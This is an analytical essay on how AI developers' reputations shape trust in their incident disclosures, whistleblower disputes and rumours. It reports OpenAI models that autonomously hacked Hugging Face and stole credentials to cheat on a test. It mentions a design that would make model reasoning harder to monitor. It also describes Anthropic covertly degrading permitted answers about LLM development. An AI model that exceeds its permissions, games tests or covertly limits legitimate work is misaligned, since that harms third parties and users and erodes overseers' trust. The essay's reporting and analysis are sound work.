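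Some details of Anthropic's report suggest that it was not just advertising. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had invented passwords and presented public information as secret, which a company interested only in advertising would probably have omitted. It also corrected the text within a day, changing a claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to one that it made thousands in total, often several per second. A suspicious reader will notice that the error had exaggerated Claude's speed, but Anthropic admitted it openly.

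The critics had interests too. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download. The charge doesn't fit the case well, because the attackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, though Anthropic could argue that it caught them only because it can watch how people use Claude. Murray (2025), an academic who disclosed defence funding and past funding from Google and Facebook, was more measured in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, finding the claims vague and not very surprising, since many steps in a break-in resemble ordinary programming. If so, Anthropic may have presented something specialists already expected as a historic first, which is a lesser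 fault than making it up.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. A large developer might welcome expensive safety rules because it can afford to follow them and a start-up can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming start-ups.

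Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark compared AI to a mysterious creature and argued that people could learn to live with it only by admitting what it was. According to 404 Media, Clark also thought companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei responded that getting AI right meant making useful products and "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", Market Briefs reported. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have their own reasons to dislike rules that burden small companies.

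The dispute grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation. If a company's warnings are taken as a sign that it wants regulation, and an employee who leaves in alarm is assumed to be part of the plan, no evidence from inside the company could count against the theory.

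Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made a similar accusation that month when he told CBS that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030 and that the people predicting disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know their motives. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang considered concerns about AI safety legitimate but thought the developers were really asking for relief from existing laws. Most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so a slowdown in AI development would probably hurt the company's sales.

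The warnings made no sense to Huang, so he concluded that the people giving them must want something else. That is reasonable only for someone who already knows the warnings are baseless. A self-serving warning can be true, as when a locksmith says there have been burglaries in the street. If a developer would give the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is not evidence either way, and the reader's estimate of the danger should not change. Suspicion is a reason to ignore the warning and look for other evidence, not to conclude that the danger is absent.

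Both critics also proposed something close to a costly signal. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reported that Sacks told the developers to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Huang said a company can always choose not to launch an unsafe product, and that if the labs truly couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026)).

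A company that gave up revenue because of its own warnings would be easier to believe, but an honest company might still refuse to do so. If it thinks its rivals would overtake it, it will expect to lose a great deal by stopping alone without making anyone safer, so it will ask for rules that bind everyone. A self-serving company would ask for the same rules. Developers' attempt to slow down together has also drawn suspicion. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust lawsuit whose plaintiffs call their agreement to slow development self-serving and anticompetitive.

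Amodei has kept asking for regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in December that Amodei's latest proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That he has persisted after a year of such accusations is some evidence that he believes what he says, but a company that expected to profit from the rules would also persist.

### What the victim could confirm

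When OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, sceptics also had an account from another party, which they had lacked in 2025. In *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, the newsletter writer mtslive first made the expected joke, congratulating OpenAI's chief executive on "brilliant marketing" copied from Anthropic. The writer then called the story "the real deal" and went through the chronology, starting with Hugging Face's own report, which had appeared before OpenAI's and attracted little attention.

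Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system of AI agents that stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, had hired outside forensic specialists and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A publicity stunt would have required Hugging Face to deceive the police for OpenAI's benefit, or OpenAI to deliberately commit a serious crime and then confess to it.

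Hugging Face had an interest in some of what it reported. It hosts models that anyone can download, and it reported that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, so it had used an open one. But this was unflattering to companies like OpenAI, and Hugging Face had to admit flaws in its own systems to report the attack. Its evidence strongly supports some parts of OpenAI's account but doesn't cover others.

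| Part of OpenAI's account | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face and stole credentials | Hugging Face, from its own logs |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Partly Hugging Face, which could compare the credentials involved |
| The models acted to cheat on a test, without anyone telling them to attack | At first only OpenAI; later, outside reviewers using records that OpenAI supplied |
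| One of the models was more capable than any OpenAI had released | At the time, only OpenAI |

The claims most useful for advertising are in the last two rows, and Hugging Face could not confirm them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent and found it "mind-blowing" that everything had happened autonomously, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. But Delangue could see only what the agents did once they reached his company, and presumably relied on OpenAI for what they had been told to do. mtslive similarly said that outsiders couldn't judge how far the models had exceeded their instructions without seeing those instructions.

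OpenAI's wording in July could be read as a boast. Its post attributed the attack partly to "an even more capable pre-release model", as ITPro reported, which sounds like an upcoming product. In its August technical report, OpenAI described the model mainly behind the attack as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. That makes the admission less useful as advertising, although it may still impress investors.

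The way OpenAI discovered its responsibility also doesn't look staged. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. After investigating, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. A company trying to look formidable would be unlikely to invent a story in which its victim had acted first.

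Other critics accused OpenAI of downplaying the incidents instead. Two days after the admission, Combs (2026) raised both possibilities in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. By late September Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, had accused the company of dragging its feet and of calling attacks "interactions". Marcus's charge seems to contradict the advertising theory, since an advertiser wants its story to sound big and to come out quickly. A company could still play up its models' skill while minimizing its staff's carelessness. OpenAI's August account of the warnings its staff had missed counts against that combination, though state officials were already asking questions by then.

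### Whether the capability was news

An admission of danger works as a boast only if it tells people something they didn't know. On 22 July, a day after OpenAI's announcement, the research group Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that specialists should not have been surprised by what the models could do. It counted at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities that the models had to exploit, and listed earlier tests showing comparable skill. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, which would take human experts several days. The testing firm Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered new vulnerabilities in widely used software.

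The AI Security Institute, a government body, had already published evidence that OpenAI's models could hack, which weakens the advertising theory in two ways. Such an attack was more likely than most people assumed, so OpenAI's account needed less proof. OpenAI also had little need of an embarrassing accident to show that its models could hack. The institute's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done.

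However, few people read test results, while a real break-in gets wide news coverage, so an accident could still advertise a skill that specialists had known about for months. Epoch AI's argument also covers only what the models were able to do. Epoch AI considered it a separate and very important matter that the models chose to do something that would be a serious crime for a person, merely to cheat on a test. That choice is hard to present as a selling point, because a bank may want a model that can find holes in its defences, but not one that attacks a third party without being asked.

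The incidents that Anthropic reported in July are harder to test in this way, because no victim had already published an account of them. Outsiders generally have the least evidence for checking admissions that nobody could have forced. But Anthropic had notified the three organisations, which could each search their records and contradict the company if its account was false.

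## How a developer's reputation affects whether whistleblowers are believed

A whistleblower is an insider, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation to someone who might act on it. Hugging Face could check much of OpenAI's account of the July attack against its own logs, but when an employee accuses a developer, there is often no second set of records. The company holds most of the documents, so the public has to weigh the employee's word against the company's.

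### An insider's word against a company's

An employee's access makes their accusation more credible, though people may discount it somewhat if they suspect a grievance. If a confidentiality agreement also stops the employee from showing their evidence, an honest accusation can look as vague as an invented one.

A company accused by a whistleblower may have good reasons to withhold details, such as staff privacy or a possible lawsuit, so it tends to issue a general denial and rely on its reputation to be believed. A denial is weak evidence if the company would also deny true accusations. A reputation for admitting embarrassing facts should therefore make its denials more believable, while a reputation for excellent products should make little difference.

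Companies can also pay or pressure departing employees to say nothing, which makes silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose 20 people leave a company with a serious hidden problem, and each has a 10% chance of speaking about it. There is a 12% chance that all 20 stay silent. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance of complete silence rises to 82%. Someone who thought a hidden problem was as likely as not, and then heard nothing, should lower that estimate to 11% in the first case but only to 45% in the second. Someone who doesn't know about the agreement will therefore find the silence far too reassuring.

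### Who exposes companies, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large U.S. companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the securities regulator (7%). Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

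Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Much of health care's revenue comes from the government, and U.S. law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and the study could include only frauds that came out, but the gap is large. AI safety staff have nearly the opposite incentives. Much of what worries them is legal, so no reward is available for reporting it, and many of them own shares that would lose value if people believed their warnings.

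Investors take employees' public accusations of financial misconduct seriously. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, found that the accused company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around an accusation. Accused companies were also more likely than similar ones to correct their accounts or face shareholder lawsuits later, which suggests that the accusations were often well founded.

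Many employees complain internally first. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports that employees of U.S. public companies made through hotlines and similar systems run by one large provider. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. A one standard deviation increase in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the following three years.

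The obvious explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. Employees may also report more at companies that were already well run, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, a large number of internal complaints is weak evidence that a company behaves badly. An outsider who learns that a developer's staff have raised hundreds of safety concerns should compare that number with the number raised at rival developers.

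### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

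Sam Altman replied a day later that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published documents from 2023, some of them signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. Executives can sign papers without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. But after that, anyone who believed him was relying on his reputation rather than the documents.

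On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from the ban on criticising the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, and said it would remove the ban from its standard papers. In July, lawyers for a group of whistleblowers complained to the securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from warning the authorities. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

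Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. That summer its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism and some had been unclear about whether people could mention the agreements. McCandlish said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

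OpenAI backed down within a week mainly because the accusation was about a document. Former employees had copies, a journalist could read them, and a lawyer could say what they meant. Kokotajlo's refusal also made him more believable, because few people with a mere grudge would give up most of their savings. (He kept the equity in the end, but did not expect to when he refused.)

### The right to warn

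On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI changed its terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a lot about their systems' risks but have only weak obligations to share it. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections don't help much because they cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

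They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should let staff discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets.
- If other channels fail, companies should not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks.

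The last is the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide when the company's own channels had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for accusing the company of recklessness without giving many details. The signatories could fairly answer that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details, and that this was their whole complaint. But readers could still check only the signatories' names and jobs, and for six of them not even those.

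OpenAI could respond to the signatories by appealing to its record, without addressing whether they were right. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was important. The company also mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board safety committee. Two months later, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that a "chilling effect" was discouraging OpenAI staff from publishing research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was suitable to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

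### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's review of the attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

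When OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each described on social media the reason they had heard for the firing.

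| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and kept his managers informed |
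| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues also denied giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article reported a supposed new design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to give outside evaluators less access, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

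OpenAI said the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company needed "a high degree of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

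Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the review. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

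Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives had replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Casar about its safety practices did not mention those warnings. On the day of the new letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, run on records of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is good news about the new monitors, but it also suggests that better monitoring in July might have helped, as the two employees had apparently thought.

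### What observers could check

The documents at the centre of the 2024 dispute became public that year. Those at the centre of the 2026 dispute had still not been made public by the end of October, so most observers had to decide whom to trust.

| Claim | Made by | What would test it | Position at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak was supposed to talk to METR | The researchers | OpenAI's instructions to Korbak, METR's records | Press reports confirmed his role; METR declined to comment on the dismissals |
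| The three shared no confidential information with outsiders | The researchers | Their messages | Some messages may have deleted themselves |
| Wang had asked for her email access to end | Wang | Her request to the IT department | OpenAI had it, if it existed |
| The three broke clear policies more than once | OpenAI | The policies and a list of breaches | OpenAI had published no list |
| Safety concerns played no part | OpenAI | The discussions of the people who decided | Nobody outside had seen them |

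The accounts overlap more than the public argument suggested. OpenAI said that the misconduct "went beyond" the work with an evaluator, so it seems to accept that this work was part of the problem. Korbak and colleagues said that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that they had followed the rules in force at the time. Quite possibly, the three did something that OpenAI's rules forbade, they reasonably thought it was allowed, and the company would have let it pass if they had been talking to someone less inconvenient to it. In that case, OpenAI's statement that it did not fire them for raising concerns could be literally true, and an employee who wanted to talk to METR would still have had good reason to be nervous.

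The deleted messages are ambiguous as well. Many people in security routinely set their messages to delete automatically, and a researcher handling sensitive material might do so out of caution. But several states had asked OpenAI that summer to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, which gave it a legitimate reason to object to staff using that setting. Constantin doesn't report that OpenAI cited this reason. The deletions also removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or the company.

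OpenAI's history affected how people filled these gaps, in what looks like another instance of the Velcro effect. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported that campaigners were calling the three researchers whistleblowers on the day the news broke, a week before the three published their side. The researchers never used the word in their own letter, and they denied passing any secrets to outsiders. Calling them whistleblowers assumes that OpenAI punished them for speaking up, which was the point in dispute. People who remembered the exit agreements had some reason to find this plausible, and the wiki affair had already made many of them doubt OpenAI's good faith.

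They could also point to earlier disputes. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. In early 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

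A series like this is evidence that OpenAI retaliates against critics, but probably weaker evidence than it seems. Safety staff handle some of the company's most sensitive material, so some of them will break the rules on it, and their dismissals attract more press than those of salespeople. A fair test would compare critics with colleagues who had done the same things but kept quiet. The researchers' own letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for slower AI development, and OpenAI evidently did not dismiss most of them. This suggests that the company tolerates critical opinions, but it is weak evidence against the narrower charge, which is about contact with outside evaluators.

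Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, avoided many of these difficulties. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards superhuman AI and gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had not dismissed him, so there was no misconduct to argue about. He also gave a judgement about where the industry was heading rather than revealing a secret, and anyone could compare that judgement with incidents the companies had already admitted.

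Coxon's warning spread so widely partly because it came after a summer of those admissions. The same fact limits what his inside position added, since outsiders had already said much the same. An insider is most useful when they know something that nobody else does, and that is also when the public has the least to check them against. (Forgers exploit the same difficulty by inventing insiders.)

### Legal protection

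A whistleblower law can make whether a whistleblower is believed depend less on the developer's reputation, by specifying who has to prove what. The details of these rules matter a great deal for cases like Korbak's.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. It also bans contracts that would prevent such reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include all three dismissed researchers. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. If an employee shows in court that a protected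 report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But the report has to go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. Telling METR, Redwood Research or a journalist doesn't count. The act also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a worry that a company's monitoring is weak might not qualify.

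The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. People can report inside the company or to the authorities, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous channel in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no proper response or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or obvious. Once someone shows they made a protected report and suffered harm at work afterwards, the employer has to prove it acted for other, justified reasons. If that rule had applied to OpenAI's dismissals and the researchers' conversations had counted as protected reports, a general statement about trust would not have been enough to justify the dismissals.

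US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The last category addresses the 2024 complaint that existing laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Workers who won a case could get their jobs back with double back pay, and they could not waive their rights under the bill in an employment contract. The bill covers reports to regulators, to Congress and within the company, so it too would not protect a researcher who contacted only an independent evaluator.

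## How reputation affects belief in unproven and fabricated allegations

Korbak, Balesni and Wang made their accusations under their own names, and nobody disputed that they had worked at OpenAI. Many accusations against technology companies come from people whose identity or evidence is much harder to check. Some of these accusations stay unproven and a few turn out to be fabricated, but readers usually react before they know which, so their opinion of the accused company has more influence on whether they believe the accusation.

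### How easy forgery changes the odds

Suppose someone leaks an internal document in which a company's managers agree to hide a safety incident. Before the leak, readers put the chance of such a cover-up at 5% if the company has a good reputation and 30% if it has a bad one. If a document like this surfaces at about 40% of guilty companies and 2% of innocent ones, its likelihood ratio is 20.

Multiplying the odds by 20 raises the 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) to about 51% (20 to 19), and the 30% chance (3 to 7) to about 90% (60 to 7).

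If AI tools made such documents easy to forge, one might surface for 28% of innocent companies. Guilty companies would attract forgeries as well as genuine leaks, so one might surface for 56% of them, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.

| Company's name | Chance of guilt before the document | After it, if such documents are hard to forge | After it, if they are easy to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
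| Good | 5% | 51% | 10% |
| Bad | 30% | 90% | 46% |

Reputation matters more relative to a document when documents are easy to forge, even though the gap between the two companies is nearly the same in the last two columns, at 38 and 37 points. A well-regarded company with a document against it looks guiltier than a badly regarded company without one if documents are hard to forge (51% against 30%), but much less guilty if they are easy to forge (10% against 30%). This is because a bad reputation multiplies the odds of guilt by about eight in this example, which is less than strong evidence does but more than weak evidence does.

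Easy forgery therefore protects a well-regarded company even if the document is genuine and the company is guilty, because a reader who reasons correctly still puts the chance of guilt at 10%. It also helps a badly regarded company, but a document that anyone could have made leaves readers thinking that company is almost as likely to be guilty as not.

An accuser can compensate by finding more evidence. Four or five independent pieces with a likelihood ratio of 2 are together worth about as much as one with a ratio of 20. Ten documents from one anonymous person are not independent, because that person could have forged all of them.

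### The food-delivery hoax

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food-delivery company. The user wrote that the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and that it gave drivers a "desperation score" so it could withhold well-paid orders from those who would accept anything. The post did not name the company. It received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

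Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, attributes the story's reach partly to a widespread and fairly well-founded belief that algorithms secretly cheat consumers. Delivery and ride-hailing companies had been involved in real scandals, including DoorDash's use of drivers' tips and Uber's use of a tool to evade officials. Because the post's author accused nobody in particular, readers could judge the claim by their opinion of the whole industry.

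Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton exposed the hoax. Newton asked the hoaxer for proof of identity and received a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge with the name hidden. The next day the hoaxer sent an 18-page "confidential" paper full of charts and formulas, which fooled Newton at first.

Several things then made Newton suspicious. The paper was supposedly about the design of one AI system, yet it supported every accusation in the post, including those unrelated to that system. It also became steadily more lurid, and included a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. The author mentioned that other reporters had the paper too, asked when Newton would publish, and could not suggest a colleague who might explain the paper.

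Newton uploaded the picture of the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect a hidden watermark in images made by Google's AI, and learned that Google's AI had made most or all of it. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company found mistakes in the paper and explained that companies write narrow reports on particular experiments, not sinister plans. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the account a few hours later.

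The watermark check was decisive only because the forger had used Google's tool. Asking for a name works against forgers in general, but it will also drive away some genuine insiders. They have more to lose by giving one, as the anonymous signatures on the *Right to Warn* letter suggest. Refusing to give a name is therefore fairly weak evidence of a hoax, and Newton was right to look for other signs.

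Newton wrote that for most of his career the paper would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. An AI system can now produce a similar paper in minutes and a badge in seconds, so detailed evidence no longer takes most of the effort that used to make it convincing.

Newton showed that the badge was fake and, with the engineer's help, that the paper was nonsense. This is good reason to ignore the post, but it doesn't show that delivery companies treat drivers well. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance of such a scheme before reading the post should return to about 30% once it has been debunked. Trusting the industry more than before would be a mistake that helps any company that is hiding wrongdoing.

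### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

A false claim can spread without forged documents if the company's reputation is bad enough. Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company, sold an AI assistant called Natasha that was meant to help customers create apps easily. After the company collapsed in May 2025, social media users spread the false claim that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be software, and several news sites repeated it.

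Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, talked to former employees and concluded that the story was untrue. A team at Builder.ai had developed a real code-writing tool on top of other companies' language models. The company also employed hundreds of human developers to build customers' apps, and the story may have begun as a garbled account of their work. Nobody has shown that the people who first posted it deliberately made it up.

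Readers had good reasons to think badly of Builder.ai. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated its use of AI and relied heavily on human programmers. By the time it collapsed, it also faced reports that it had greatly overstated its sales. A record of exaggeration makes it likely that a company has misled people about something, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular lie. The story about the engineers was also implausible, since people can't type out working code at the speed of a language model. Many who repeated it seem to have checked it only against the company's reputation.

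### Denials, true and false

When people know that evidence can be forged, a guilty company can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politicians more support than apologising or staying silent did. This worked against written reports but hardly at all against video.

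Accusations against AI developers mostly rest on memos, logs and screenshots, which are closer to the written reports that people were willing to dismiss, but the result may be weaker for companies. Voters often want a reason to go on supporting a politician from their own side, and few people feel that way about a software company. Denial is also risky for a company because a court or a former employee may later authenticate the document, and Coombs warned that a denial that turns out to be false adds to the damage.

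Even a true denial may not undo the harm to an innocent company. Tybout, Calder and Sternthal (1981) studied a rumour that McDonald's put worm meat in its hamburgers. Telling people the rumour was false did not repair their opinion of the restaurant, but asking them ordinary questions about the McDonald's they usually went to did, apparently because it reminded them of other things about it. *Incrimination through Innuendo* (Wegner et al., 1981) found that a newspaper headline denying wrongdoing could still harm a person's image, though less than a headline asserting it.

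DoorDash and Uber Eats therefore took some risk by answering a post that named neither of them. According to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, wrote "This is not DoorDash" within hours, and an Uber executive called the allegations "completely made up". PR Daily's writer thought they were right to respond quickly. Because so many people were already guessing which company it was, silence would probably have hurt them more than responding. DoorDash also published an account of how it works, which resembles the approach that helped McDonald's.

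Two other findings are relevant to AI developers. Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000) studied denials of rumours that an organisation would close and found that a denial worked better if people considered its source honest. Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that people abandon a false explanation more easily if they have another to replace it. Participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas unless they also learned of another possible cause, such as arson.

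In November 2026 Anthropic denied an accusation and offered an alternative explanation, the response this research would support. But five months earlier it had done something similar to what it was denying.

### The limits that Anthropic hid in June

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement listed three areas in which a weaker model would take over and the user would be notified: hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model. The system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks, described limits in a fourth area, help with building the most advanced language models. Anthropic would make these answers less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and the limits would "not be visible to the user".

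Anthropic said in the system card that it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a critical post that tries to make the best case for the policy, suggests that hiding the limits makes them harder to get round, because people do this by trial and error and a notice would show them each time they had failed.

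But the post's main objection is that silence also keeps honest users from knowing when Anthropic has limited a harmless request, so they can't complain. "Frontier LLM development" was also vaguely defined. The post's author and several friends who worked on AI safety couldn't tell whether their own research would count, so any disappointing answer they got might have been deliberate.

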